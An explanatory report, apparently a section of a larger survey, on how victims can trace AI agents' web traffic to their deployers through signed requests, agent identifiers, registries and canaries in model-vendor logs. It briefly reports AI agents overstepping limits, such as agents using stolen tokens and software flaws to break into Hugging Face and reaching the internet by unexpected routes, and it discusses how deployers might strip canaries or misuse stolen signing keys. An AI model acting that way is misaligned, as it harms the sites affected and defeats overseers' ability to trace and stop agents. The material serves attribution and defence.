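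A deployer can also publish a list of the addresses its agents use, so that sites can check visitors against it. This works well for a company that owns its addresses. On a shared cloud, the host owns them and usually publishes them in its own list. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the newest draft of the protocol, points out that little ties such an address to the customer renting the server. Larkfield could buy its own block of addresses, but that is expensive and takes specialist knowledge, and the block might have a bad reputation from its previous owner.

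In a reverse DNS check, the site looks up the hostname registered for the visitor's address, then looks up that hostname to confirm that it leads back to the same address. But the owner of the address controls which hostname is registered for it, so a rented server often has a hostname in the cloud host's domain. Larkfield would have to arrange a record for every server, even those it used for only an hour.

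A separate password for each site would avoid these problems, but Larkfield would have to agree on one with the appliance shop before its agents visited.

### How a deployer signs a request

Web Bot Auth applies RFC 9421, a general standard for signing web messages published in February 2024. It relies on a pair of keys, which are long numbers generated together. The private key creates signatures. Anyone who has the public key can check those signatures but cannot create new ones. If Larkfield adopted the protocol, it would work like this:

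1. Larkfield generates a key pair and keeps the private key secret.
2. It publishes the public key in a directory, a small file at a fixed path on its own domain: `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`.
3. When an agent makes a request, Larkfield's software writes out chosen parts of it in a fixed format, adds the time, and signs the resulting text with the private key.
4. The software adds three fields to the request, containing the signature, a list of what it covers, and the domain that hosts the directory.
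5. The shop's server fetches the directory, unless it already has a recent copy, and finds the right public key.
6. The server rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and checks the signature against it. If anyone has changed a signed part, the check fails.

A company that protects the shop's website can carry out the last two steps for the shop. The request might look like this, with the long lines broken up, the signature shortened, and the key identifier taken from a test key in the draft.

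```
GET /dishwashers/model-40 HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://larkfield.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1791813720;expires=1791813780;
    keyid="poqkLGiymh_W0uP6PZFw-dvez3QJT5SolqXBCW38r0U";
    tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:k7YcR2...Qw==:
```

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `Signature-Agent` | The domain where Larkfield publishes its directory |
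| `sig1` | A label that connects the three signature fields |
| `@method`, `@authority`, `@path` | The signature covers the type of request (GET), the shop's domain and the page |
| `signature-agent` | The signature also covers Larkfield's domain, so nobody can substitute another |
| `created`, `expires` | 14:02 and 14:03 UTC on 12 October 2026, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
| `keyid` | A fingerprint of the public key, which tells the shop which key to use |
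| `tag` | Marks this as a Web Bot Auth signature |
| `Signature` | The signature itself |

The shop may verify the signature, find it invalid, or be unable to decide, for example because Larkfield's directory is offline. Meunier and Major advise sites to keep the undecided requests separate, since an outage is not evidence of fraud.

A site that checks signatures carelessly could still attribute a request to the wrong company. Suppose an attacker publishes a key on its own domain and the shop stores it by its fingerprint alone. The attacker then signs a request with that key but names Larkfield's domain. The shop recognises the key, so it attributes the request to Larkfield without checking Larkfield's directory. Meunier and Major therefore require sites to store each key together with the address it came from.

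### Replay, rotation and stolen keys

Anyone who sees a signed request can replay it, meaning copy it and send it again. Encryption hides requests from most outsiders, so a replay would most likely come from a party that sees them unencrypted, such as a relay that decrypts traffic. The copy works only at the same site, because the signature covers the site's domain. If the signature covers nothing else about the request, it works for any page on that site until it expires.

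Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last at most 24 hours. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, reports that Cloudflare suggests about one minute, because it does not check whether a sender has reused a nonce, a random value meant to be used once. A long lifetime makes the signature weaker evidence of how much traffic a deployer sent. If Larkfield's signatures lasted a day and covered only the shop's domain, somebody could have produced most of the 40,000 page loads by replaying one of them. Somebody who copied the signature in the example above could replay it for only one minute and only to load one page.

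The signature also does not cover text that an agent submits in a form, unless the deployer adds a digest, a short code computed from that text. Signing the path of an address does not protect anything after the question mark. An agent that edits a wiki through a page request, as on DseWiki, would probably put its message there, so the signature would have to cover the full address to prove who wrote the message.

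To replace a key, Larkfield publishes the new key beside the old one, starts using it, and later removes the old one. Sites still recognise Larkfield because they identify it by the directory's address.

A stolen key is harder to deal with, because the protocol has no way to revoke one. Larkfield can delete the key from its directory, but a site will accept the thief's signatures until its stored copy of the directory expires, which could take up to a day with the sample directory in the draft. Theft by AI agents is a realistic risk, since OpenAI's agents found 14 working Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset. If they had found a company's signing key, they could have signed requests as that company, and a victim would have had unusually convincing evidence against the wrong company.

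### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone signed the covered parts of the request with a private key matching a public key in the named directory. According to Meunier and Major, it does not indicate "who operates the Agent". It also does not show that the agent is harmless or that anyone authorized its actions.

The victim still has to identify the organization behind the domain. This is easy for a famous domain and usually easy for an ordinary business with a website. But a criminal can register a domain under a false name, sign every request correctly and abandon the domain the next day. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for honest senders who want sites to recognise them.

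Even an unfamiliar domain has some value to a victim. The appliance shop could see that two hundred agents at different addresses used the same directory, and limit them as one visitor. With IP addresses alone, it might have had to guess which requests belonged together.

The signature may also belong to an intermediary. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service on which other companies run agents, signs browser traffic with Amazon's key. Rijo reports that Amazon plans to introduce separate keys for customers. Until it does, if Larkfield's agents visited a shop through AgentCore, the shop would learn only that they used Amazon's service and would have to ask Amazon which customer ran them. Cloudflare Radar's *Bot Information for AGI Agent* labels one verified shopping agent "Intermediary", which means end users can control what it does.

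Meunier and Major partly address this by allowing several signatures on one request. In their example, a person's agent signs a request and passes it to a remote browser service, which adds its own signature. This could have helped in the dispute between Cloudflare and Perplexity over traffic from BrowserBase. If BrowserBase had signed all its requests and Perplexity had signed its share of them, Cloudflare could have counted each company's traffic. But an intermediary's signature does not show that the customer authorized it to act.

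The protocol is designed not to identify individuals. Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to one person, because sites could use it to track that person. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes the resulting problem, that sites see the intermediary but not the user, and introduces a collaborative approach to it. Being unable to identify the user matters little for stopping a swarm.

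### A contact for complaints

A related proposal, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), defines a public file, called a Signature Agent card, in which a deployer describes its agents. The card would give victims a way to contact the deployer. A site can find the card through the request's Signature-Agent field or in a registry, which is a list of cards.

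The card has a "contacts" field for reliable ways to reach the deployer, typically email addresses. The example is a support address for the bot, but a deployer could also list an address for urgent complaints. The field is optional, and the proposal does not require anyone to answer within a set time or to have authority to stop an agent. A deployer could comply fully by listing an inbox that staff read once a day, like the one at Services Australia.

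Other fields could help a victim explain the problem. Larkfield might state that its agents normally send ten requests a second and never more than a hundred. If the shop received three hundred a second, it could tell Larkfield that the agents had exceeded their published limit, which a careless deployer would take more seriously than a general complaint about bots. Guerreiro and colleagues have not yet settled the format for these rates, so software cannot rely on it.

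### Adoption by late 2026

Several large companies now sign at least some of their agents' requests.

| Agent or service | What its operator signs | Whom the signature identifies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | Outbound requests | OpenAI |
| Google-Agent | A subset, as an experiment | Google |
| Muse and Meta-WebIndexer | A small number since about 12 October | Meta |
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | Browser traffic | Amazon, whichever customer runs the agent |

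Jérôme Segura of DataDome noticed Meta's unannounced signatures in traffic to its customers' sites, according to *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026). Segura described the signed requests as "a relatively small number" and said DataDome still needed browser fingerprints to recognise the rest.

Cloudflare checks signatures across its network, and DataDome checks Meta's signatures for its customers. Google advises site owners to keep relying mainly on IP addresses and reverse DNS, and to use signatures as a supplement. That is sensible while Google signs only some requests, because a site that required signatures would block genuine Google requests.

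None of these companies has said what share of all traffic is signed. Meunier and Major write only that most web requests are unsigned. PPC Land, citing Cloudflare's data, reports that automated systems made 57.4 percent of requests for web content in June 2026. The partial rollouts at Google and Meta suggest that deployers signed only a small part of these automated requests.

The standard is late. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, chartered a working group in October 2025. The group had until 30 April 2026 to send the signing method to the steering group that approves standards, according to the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* history. The IETF's (2026) agenda for a meeting that month still included two talks on use cases. The working group adopted the draft as its own document only on 1 September, four months after the deadline, and had not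 yet sent it for approval. The group was also due in April to deliver a way of conveying more information about bots. The Signature Agent Card could fill that role, but in June it was still a proposal by individual members.

Companies are using the protocol despite the delay, but its details can still change. Some deployers send an older form of the Signature-Agent field, which sites may choose to reject.

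### The choke-point dispute

Many critics worry more about how sites will use the signatures than about the cryptography. If popular sites start to require signatures, bots without a recognised one could lose access to much of the web. The few companies that check signatures for millions of sites would then decide which bots to recognise.

At a meeting in Montréal in November 2025, Daniel Gillmor asked the working group to imagine a bot that the consumer organization Consumer Reports uses to check the prices a shop shows to anonymous visitors. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop can block it or show it different prices. Gillmor also argued that bots and sites would probably keep trying to outwit each other, so the main effect might be a fast lane for wealthy companies. Alissa Cooper doubted that a bot's identity was a good guide to its behaviour. There was enough disagreement that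 the chairs dropped the detailed presentations and returned to the purpose of the work (IETF, 2025).

Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare replied that supporters also wanted fair access for bots, whose browsing patterns differ from people's. Anyone with a domain can publish a key without permission from a central authority. Akamai argues that public keys let sites check bots without fixed lists or "opaque partnerships". A small deployer on a shared cloud may therefore find it easier to prove its identity.

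Mark Nottingham, who presented the original case for the work, acknowledged that bots build up reputations over time, which could concentrate traffic among established ones. An early *DRAFT Charter* said the design should not introduce new "choke points". The approved version has a weaker instruction, that the group take care "to avoid architectural bottlenecks".

The replies are convincing about the protocol but less so about its use. Cloudflare requires operators to register their directories before it treats their bots as verified, so a deployer that publishes a valid key still depends on Cloudflare's approval. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in the result. It added signatures to its verification program on the same day in July 2025 that it began testing a service that lets sites charge crawlers.

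Attribution does not require sites to refuse unsigned visitors. The appliance shop could admit everyone as before and check signatures only when it needed to complain. But deployers would have less reason to sign if signing did not give them better access.

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a different system that would let sites separate wanted from unwanted traffic and rate-limit traffic without linking a request to a particular sender. This answers Gillmor's concern much better and might have kept the shop's website online, but the shop would still not know whom to contact. The working group planned to spend 40 minutes on each proposal at its July 2026 meeting (IETF, 2026), so the choice between identity and anonymity was still open.

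### Signatures and the 2026 incidents

How much signing helps in an incident depends largely on where the deployer adds the signature. If each agent signs its own requests, an agent that finds an unexpected route to the internet may send unsigned ones. It is safer for the deployer to sign every request at the gateway where traffic leaves its network. The gateway has to decrypt outgoing requests to do this, because the signature sits inside them. It also has to sign requests from internal servers that staff normally trust, such as the one OpenAI's agents used to reach the internet.

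This arrangement would have helped most on DseWiki, where nearly all the edits came directly from a commercial cloud. If OpenAI had signed the edits as they left its systems, the moderator who noticed the posts on 2 June could in principle have identified OpenAI's domain that day. But the wiki's twenty-year-old software would not have checked signatures, and ordinary server logs do not record them. A site that stored the signed parts of each request could check them months later, even after the signatures had expired. It would also need a dated copy of the public key, because the deployer might have replaced it by then.

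Signatures would have helped Services Australia less, because it had not noticed the breach and so had no reason to check who sent the requests. After OpenAI's email arrived, signed requests in the portal's logs could have helped staff find what the agent had done.

The protocol can still work through a residential proxy, which normally passes encrypted requests along unchanged. Larkfield's signature would therefore reach the shop even though the IP address belonged to a household. This removes one of the main obstacles to attributing traffic from a careless deployer that signs its requests.

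In the Hugging Face intrusion, by contrast, the screenshot service and the hijacked application at Modal made new requests from outside OpenAI's network, so Hugging Face would have received requests that were either unsigned or signed by the screenshot company. If OpenAI had signed requests leaving its network, the agents' requests to those two services would have carried its signature. Hugging Face might then have identified OpenAI by asking the screenshot company or Modal's customer, if either had kept the signatures. The same applies to the Portuguese web archive through which agents reached a US Department of Education site.

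The victim learns nothing about the sender from a missing signature. Meunier and Major warn sites against treating one as a sign that a visitor is automated, human or trying to hide. Even an unsigned request that uses Meta's name may be genuine, because Meta signs only some of its traffic. If a deployer publicly committed to signing everything, an unsigned request in its name would be more suspicious, but the deployer's agents might still have sent it by a route the deployer had missed.

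## Agent identifiers, delegation credentials and registries

A victim can trace a valid Web Bot Auth signature to a domain name, but the signature does not show which of a company's agents sent the request or who authorised it. Several proposals would supply this information by giving each agent an identifier, a credential recording who authorised it, or an entry in a registry.

### What an identifier attaches to

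*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifying each "instance" of an AI system, roughly one user's session with it. Two people using ChatGPT may share a model but have separate instances, and an attacker could hijack one while the other behaves normally. An instance's ID is most like an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one plane and can be used to look up its maintenance history.

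The company running the system would issue the identifier and could attach information such as earlier incidents, safety test results, the model's standing instructions, and a link to the instance that created this one. That link would be especially useful for a swarm. If one Larkfield agent had started the two hundred that overloaded the appliance shop, their identifiers would all lead back to it, and Larkfield could stop the faulty run without shutting down its whole service.

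Sites would receive the identifier when an agent contacted them. The issuer could reserve sensitive details, such as the user's identity, for the authorities.

An attacker might alter an identifier on its way to the site, forge one in a reputable company's name, or copy a genuine one onto other agents. Encryption prevents alteration, and digital signatures let the site detect forgeries. To prevent copying, the issuer has to tie the identifier to the particular agent's output. Even then, the site must trust the issuer, because someone running an open-weight model at home could issue their own identifier and put anything in it.

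Chan and colleagues do not cover chains in which one company runs a system for a second company, which adapts it and offers it to users. Larkfield is in such a chain. Identifiers issued by its model vendor would help the shop only if they also named Larkfield.

### From an identifier to a legal identity

An identifier is of little use to a victim unless somebody has checked who is behind it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls this step identity binding, which means verifying a person or company and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. Similarly, anyone can read a car's number plate, but a registry holds the link to a person.

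The link between an agent and the party responsible for it doesn't have to be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and disclose it only for legal action, or could confirm only that a real person is responsible. An agent may also need links to several parties, such as the employee who used it, the manager who reviewed its work and their employer.

Chan and colleagues also want channels through which people or other agents can report incidents. With identifiers, the appliance shop could report that one instance had reloaded a page two hundred times in twenty minutes, instead of only listing the IP addresses of the households that had relayed the traffic.

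Identifiers have an adoption problem because they work only if other parties recognise them. A company that issues them early pays for them before most sites can use them. By contrast, a tool for undoing an agent's mistakes helps the company that installs it even if no other company installs one.

### Chains of delegation

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, concentrate on whether a user authorised an agent. They build on OAuth, the standard that lets one app use part of a person's account with another without learning the password. Suppose a Larkfield customer tells an agent to buy a dishwasher through the customer's account at the shop:

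1. An identity provider checks the customer's login and issues a token for the customer.
2. The agent has its own token, which describes the agent and its limitations.
3. A delegation token links the other two and records what the customer has allowed, such as one purchase under $600 before midnight.
4. The shop checks the signatures, the spending limit and the expiry time before it accepts the order.

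The shop can verify that a recognised provider vouched for the customer, that the customer authorised this agent, and that the order is within the limits. It cannot verify that the agent understood the request or that nobody has manipulated it.

This system works much better for purchases than for runaway page loads. The shop shows its product pages to everyone, so it would have had no reason to ask for a token before the two hundred agents arrived. The delegation would also identify the customer, who cannot correct Larkfield's retry limit. To reach someone who can, the shop would need the agent's token to name Larkfield.

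### What developers have built since

Agent developers now use OAuth widely, mostly to control access. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) surveys the main systems. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects agents to tools and data. Its July 2026 revision includes an optional authorization scheme that uses OAuth 2.1, which was still an IETF draft in November. The scheme ties a token to a program, a user's consent and a set of permissions on one server. But the server identifies the user only by an account, and the scheme does not readily handle cases where one agent passes a task to another.

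MCP is also phasing out a feature that lets programs register themselves without proving who runs them. The OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, had warned that attackers could exploit this feature and that the registrations could not be traced to a responsible person.

The Agent2Agent protocol, whose first full version appeared in March 2026, gives agents "cards" that describe them to one another. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID helps organizations manage their agents' identities and access. AP2, a payments protocol, supplies proof that a user authorised an agent's purchase. Blycha and colleagues conclude that the common protocols can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it.

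NIST, the US standards agency, published a concept paper in February 2026 on how organizations could apply existing identity standards, including OAuth, to AI agents. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey from April, found that no technical standard covered the whole life of a delegation and that the United States had no federal law on AI identity.

*Agentic Communication Networks* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that networks themselves recognise an agent, the party it acts for and its authority. This could keep an agent identifiable when it moves between machines, which an IP address cannot do. But the white paper sets out a research programme and candidate technologies, so it offers nothing a victim could use today.

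### The legal case for registration

Arbel and colleagues argue that the law will have to require "thin identity", which links every agent's actions to a human principal. Anyone who runs an agent risks liability for what it does, so even a well-meaning owner has some reason to prefer one that is hard to trace. Starting another copy of an agent is also far easier than stealing a person's identity.

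They expect businesses to demand identification in some dealings, but not in enough of them. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle, for example, has no chance to check its credentials beforehand. Some agents will present false credentials, and some businesses would rather not know whom they are dealing with.

Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", a legal entity that people own and AI agents run. A public registry would record its owners and the public keys for its credentials. Agents would have to present a credential when they took economically significant actions, and businesses would have to check it. A business that failed to check could share liability for any harm the agent caused. In return for registering, owners would normally risk only the money they had put into the corporation. Arbel and colleagues also want courts to be able to penalise the corporation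 directly, but a victim does not need that power to identify the deployer.

Blycha and colleagues propose a more elaborate system, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). It would register each agent to an identified person or company, with a machine-readable record of what the agent may do. Software would check each significant action against that record beforehand, and would refuse the action or refer it to a person if it exceeded what the record permits.

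The argument for admitting only registered agents starts from an analogy with companies, which must register before they trade, and cars, which must be registered before they use public roads. Registration ensures that somebody identifiable answers for an accident, though it does not prevent every accident. An organization could adopt the rule on its own, much as a bank refuses customers who will not identify themselves. According to Blycha and colleagues, some banks already block other companies' agents from customer accounts because they cannot tell what the customer authorized.

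The analogy works well for bank accounts but less well for the open web, where an agent can read a page without asking anyone for access. There is also little evidence for AULA. A simulation comparing it with existing controls was still running in November 2026, so nobody yet knows how much harm it would prevent or how many participants it would need.

### A small developer, a foreign deployer and a hijacked agent

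A student whose agent compares prices for second-hand bicycles would have to form and fund a corporation under the scheme from Arbel and colleagues, but would benefit from limited liability in return. Arbel and colleagues also suggest a lighter version that covers only risky fields such as finance and health care, which would probably exempt the bicycle agent. AULA would be more demanding for the student, because somebody has to write the agent's permissions as legal instruments that software can apply. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that poor drafting could do more harm than good and that lawyers will need new skills. A large company can pay for this legal work much more easily than a student can.

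When the deployer is foreign, it is unclear which country's register counts. Arbel and colleagues hope that countries will recognise one another's registrations, as they do with ordinary companies. They expect that, until then, large economies will make registration a condition of doing business there. Under AULA, a site can refuse any agent without an acceptable credential, wherever its deployer is. Either approach could give a victim the name of a company abroad, but the credentials would be almost useless if the registry accepted false names. A lawful company might stop its agents as soon as it heard from the victim. If the company ignored the message, the victim would need help from the foreign registry or courts.

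A hijacked agent's actions can be attributed to its owner even if the owner is not to blame. Arbel and colleagues would treat anything an agent did under a corporation's credential as the corporation's own act, even if the agent had exceeded its instructions. Under this rule, the victim can quickly identify who is responsible, and the answer is usually right because the owner can switch the agent off. The rule may still seem harsh on an owner whose agent has followed a hostile instruction from a web page.

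If the attacker has copied the credential and is using it elsewhere, the owner can only cancel it. AULA could catch a hijacked agent that tried something outside its recorded authority, such as opening a bank account, but it would have more trouble with one that misused its normal permissions. For example, an agent with permission to read shop pages could read the same page forty thousand times unless that permission included a limit.

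### Who would enroll

Few deployers reliably identify their agents when not required to. Only seven of the 30 products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* gave sites a stable way to recognise them, and most of the 30 did not disclose by default to users or third parties that they were AI. The *Index* is based on public information up to the end of 2025, not on tests of the agents, so it may omit undocumented practices.

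A hostile deployer has even less reason to enroll. The usual reply is that valuable services could refuse unidentified agents. Even a criminal's agents may need computing power, payments or data, and they would have fewer places to get them as more banks and cloud hosts refused them. This could plausibly make it harder for criminals to operate, but it would not stop their agents from breaking in. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face with stolen credentials and through software flaws, so they never had to pass an admission check for agents.

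Refusing unidentified agents also becomes more accurate as more lawful deployers enroll. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of the agents visiting a service are hostile and none of those enroll. If 20 percent of the lawful agents have enrolled, only about 6 percent of the unidentified agents are hostile, and refusing them all would turn away many harmless agents. If 95 percent of the lawful agents have enrolled, about half of the unidentified agents are hostile. The higher share would justify more caution towards an unidentified agent, but a victim could not use it to work out who deployed that agent.

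Liability for running unregistered agents would mostly influence companies with money and reputations to lose, so it is a good tool for reaching careless deployers like Larkfield. It would add little to the risks of a criminal who already faces prison.

### Opening a pseudonym after harm

Constant identification could expose people who have done nothing wrong. If an agent carried the same identifier everywhere, sites could combine their records and learn where its user shopped, banked and sought medical advice. To address this, Arbel and colleagues point to credit cards. A merchant can check that a card is valid, while the bank keeps the cardholder's identity private unless legal process compels disclosure.

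A registry could use the same arrangement for agents. Suppose it verifies Larkfield's company details and emergency contact, then gives Larkfield a different pseudonym for every site. At the appliance shop, all of Larkfield's agents sign their requests as K7-4419. The shop can recognise them as one group, even when they connect through a residential proxy, but cannot match them with Larkfield's visits to other sites.

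| Time in 2026 | Step | What the shop knows about the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October, 14:02 | The agents start reloading the dishwasher page | Its pseudonym, K7-4419 |
| 14:35 | The shop sends the registry the pseudonym, the times and copies of signed requests | The same |
| 14:40 | The registry checks the signatures and alerts Larkfield's emergency contact | That the registry has reached it |
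| 14:55 | An engineer corrects the retry limit | That it has stopped the reloads |
| 20 October | Larkfield refuses, through the registry, to pay $4,000 for lost sales | That it disputes the claim |
| 3 November | The shop asks a court to order disclosure | The same |
| 24 November | The court grants the order after hearing Larkfield's objections through the registry | Larkfield's name and address |

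In this invented case, the shop gets the agents stopped within an hour but does not learn Larkfield's name for six weeks. The delay is acceptable because the shop needs the name only to sue. Before ordering disclosure, the court would want evidence of harm and a reason why the shop could not pursue its claim without the name. It could limit disclosure to the company behind K7-4419 on 12 October, so the shop would not learn which customer wanted a dishwasher or which other sites Larkfield's agents had visited. A court would still have to decide later whether Larkfield owed anything.

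The fast part of the process requires someone to respond at both the registry and Larkfield. If Larkfield's contact did not respond, the registry could suspend the pseudonym so that participating sites would refuse it. The registry must check the signatures before it alerts or names anyone, because an attacker might have copied K7-4419 into its own requests.

Separate pseudonyms make it harder for victims to help one another, because two shops with the same problem would see different names and might not realise that one company was responsible. The registry could tell them, but it would also attract thieves. Chan and colleagues warn that a data breach could make identifiers public, and that anyone who obtains a user's identity can pass it on. The registry can reduce the damage by storing who holds each pseudonym but not what their agents do. Sites would keep the activity records, so a thief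 would need both sets of records to reconstruct a user's history.

### Keeping the web open to newcomers

Registration could also shut out new developers, much as critics fear Web Bot Auth might. A registry could charge high fees, respond slowly or favour established companies. Blycha and colleagues would let governments accredit private registries independent of every AI company. That would help, but the registries would still depend on a common technical system. The company Nooriam currently controls AULA's specification. Blycha and colleagues suggest that an independent standards body could take over as more organizations adopt it, which would be fairer to Nooriam's competitors.

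In their 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues recommend that services limit how often agents without identifiers can make requests, rather than refuse them outright. This seems right for ordinary web pages, where a student's agent could continue comparing bicycles, though slowly. A bank could still require identification before an agent moved money.

The milder rule is hard to apply to a swarm. If two hundred unidentified agents connect from different households, a separate limit for each address may barely slow them down. The shop would have to set one limit for all unidentified agents together, and the student's agent would then compete with the swarm for the few requests allowed.

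## Tracing an agent through the model vendor's logs

Signatures and registries identify only deployers that have enrolled. Chocron and colleagues propose a method that needs no enrolment, because a deployer that uses a hosted model already has an account with the model vendor, and its agents send the vendor much of the text they read. If somebody places a canary where an agent will read it, the vendor can search its logs for the canary and see which account sent it.

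### How the protocol works

Chocron and colleagues describe five parties: the vendor, the "operator" (their word for the deployer), the agent, the victim and an authority. The authority is a body, such as a police agency or a company, that the vendor has approved in advance to request searches. Victims report to the authority and cannot ask the vendor directly.

Suppose the appliance shop reports Larkfield's agents to an authority while they are still visiting:

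1. The authority invents a canary, such as an unusual product code, and the shop adds it to the dishwasher page.
2. The shop's server records when an agent loads that page.
3. The authority sends the canary and the time to the vendor.
4. The vendor searches the text that its model received from every session active around that time.
5. If the vendor finds the canary, it either warns Larkfield itself or gives the account details to the authority, where the law allows.

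A warning is enough for a careless deployer, just as a forwarded abuse complaint is. The residential proxy makes no difference because it passes the page's text to the agent unchanged.

The canary has to reach the model, which is only one part of an agent. Ordinary software around the model may reload a failed page repeatedly without calling the model. The shop could then count 40,000 loads while the vendor's log contained only a few copies of the page, or none if every load had failed.

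The canary is easiest to place when the authority can talk to the agent, as with a chatbot or an automated scam caller. Otherwise the authority has to predict where the agent will go next. Some agents return to the same place, as the wiki agents did for a month. Others work through a predictable list, such as a company's employees, or choose targets of a recognisable type. Security companies already sell decoys for such places, including the one in Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026), but these only detect an agent, and finding its account still takes a search of the vendor's logs.

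### Exact strings and accidental matches

A lexical canary is an exact string, such as a reference code or a file name, that the vendor can find with an ordinary text search. Suppose the authority draws a six-character code at random from the letters A to Z and the digits 0 to 9, which gives 36⁶, or about 2.2 billion, possible codes. If the vendor logged ten million calls in the search window and each held one random code of this kind, the expected number of accidental matches would be 10 million divided by 2.2 billion, or about 0.005, so roughly one search in 200 would produce a false match.

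Real calls may hold many more codes, since an agent can read a whole price list at once. With a thousand codes in each call, the expected number of accidental matches rises to about 4.6. Doubling the canary's length to 12 characters lowers that number to about two billionths, so a long enough canary practically eliminates accidental matches.

A more likely source of error is someone else reading the same canary. A customer might paste the dishwasher page into a chatbot, and the code would then appear under that customer's account. The shop could avoid this by showing a different code on every visit and reporting only the codes from visits that did harm. If twenty of those codes turned up in one account, the vendor would also know that visits from twenty households belonged to one deployer. Chocron and colleagues tested only single sessions and left campaigns spread over many agents or accounts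 to later work.

### Matching patterns of meaning

Exact strings fail if software rewords the text before the model receives it. For deployers that might do this deliberately, Chocron and colleagues propose semantic canaries, which are patterns of style, topic or structure. The pattern might be a habit of adding remarks in parentheses during a conversation, or a sales layout with a countdown and a low-stock warning on a web page. The vendor finds these patterns with a classifier, a program trained to recognise them.

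A single pattern is weak evidence because many ordinary pages have countdowns. The authority therefore picks a random set of *k* patterns from a larger list, and the vendor reports a match only if it detects at least *m* of them in one session. If each pattern appeared in unrelated sessions with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of a false match would be the sum of C(*k*, *i*) × *pⁱ* × (1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻ⁱ for every *i* from *m* to *k*, where C(*k*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* patterns from *k*. With a higher *m*, the vendor reports fewer false matches but misses more of the right sessions.

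The formula assumes that the patterns are independent, and in practice it can greatly underestimate false matches. For forum threads, Chocron and colleagues set the detector for each pattern to misfire on about 1 percent of unmarked threads. With 20 patterns and a threshold of 13, the formula gives less than one false match in a billion billion threads, but the measured rate was about 1 percent. Either the detectors misfired much more often than intended, or a thread that set off one tended to set off others. An authority should therefore choose *m* from tests on real traffic, not from the formula.

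The same rule limits a deployer that tries to remove the patterns. In one of Chocron and colleagues' examples, the list has 50 patterns, the authority plants 25 and the vendor requires 18 for a match. A deployer that knows the whole list but not the selection, and removes eight patterns, escapes only if all eight were planted. The exact chance is C(25, 8) divided by C(50, 8), or 0.2 percent; their approximation gives 0.38 percent. If the deployer removed 20 patterns, it would escape about 93 percent of the time. Lowering the threshold to five would then catch it every time, since at least five planted patterns would remain, but more innocent sessions would match too.

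### What the experiments found

For the communication experiment, a small language model, Qwen 2.5-7B, wrote conversations covering 42 scenarios. Half were harmless, such as customer support, and half were malicious, such as scams. The researchers generated 50 conversations for each scenario, with and without canaries. When the text reached the agent's model unchanged, the vendor's search found nearly every lexical canary, with almost no false matches.

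A second model then reworded the messages. About a fifth of the codes survived according to the main results, but about 60 percent according to an appendix. At either rate, a single code is unreliable against rewording. The semantic canaries survived rewording much better in one-to-one chats. When 20 patterns were planted and a match required seven, the search found more than 97 percent of the marked sessions. Forum threads were harder to identify because longer texts match more patterns by chance. Keeping false matches to about 1 percent meant requiring 13 patterns, and the search then found about 73 percent of the marked threads.

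A smaller test supports planting more canaries than detection requires. *Canary-Based Attribution of AI Agents under Paraphrasing Attacks* reports that, when detection required two patterns, planting three instead of two raised the detection rate after rewording from 47.5 to 78.5 percent of 200 synthetic chats.

In the web experiment, Chocron and colleagues placed canaries in 10,000 English pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They tested seven common ways of simplifying a page, because many agents do this before passing it to the model. The six that follow fixed rules kept about 99 percent of the canaries in visible text. The seventh uses a language model to choose what to keep, and it kept between 59 and 85 percent of most kinds of visible canary. Canaries in the hidden parts of a page often vanished, even though nobody was trying to remove them. The shop should therefore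 put its canary in text that its customers can also see.

The cyber experiment was the most realistic, because an agent had to complete a task. Chocron and colleagues built 15 small websites with deliberate security flaws and asked an agent running on Qwen 3.5-9B to break in and retrieve a hidden string. They placed codes in file names, page text and other material the agent might read, and used semantic canaries in a separate test.

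| Experiment | Semantic canaries planted | Number required | Found in unaltered text | Found after rewriting | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 20 | 7 | About 100% | More than 97% | About 1% |
| Web pages | 5 | 3 | Nearly 100% | 82% | None in about 7,000 pages |
| Cyber | 5 | 1 | 100% | 100% | Near zero |

The perfect score in the cyber experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from 45 runs in each condition, and the researchers had discarded versions of the test pages that failed a check with the same classifier, so the figure for unaltered text is partly a result of that selection.

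Even a low rate of false matches can be too high for a large vendor. If 100,000 sessions were active in the search window, the chat experiment's 1 percent rate would flag about 1,000 innocent sessions along with the right one. Zero false matches in 7,000 pages is better evidence, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.04 percent, or about 40 innocent sessions. Chocron and colleagues intend the vendor to rank the matches and have staff review a short list, not to act automatically. The authority could also plant a second set of patterns and keep only the sessions that matched both times, though an innocent session with an unusual style might match twice.

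### Why evasion costs the agent performance

Chocron and colleagues designed their method to work even if the deployer knows about it, by putting canaries in material that the agent needs for its task. An agent exploring a website has to read file names to know where to go next, and a file name that serves as a canary looks like any other. A deployer that filters out everything suspicious will also filter out useful information. It also can't adjust the filter by trial and error, because it never sees the vendor's log.

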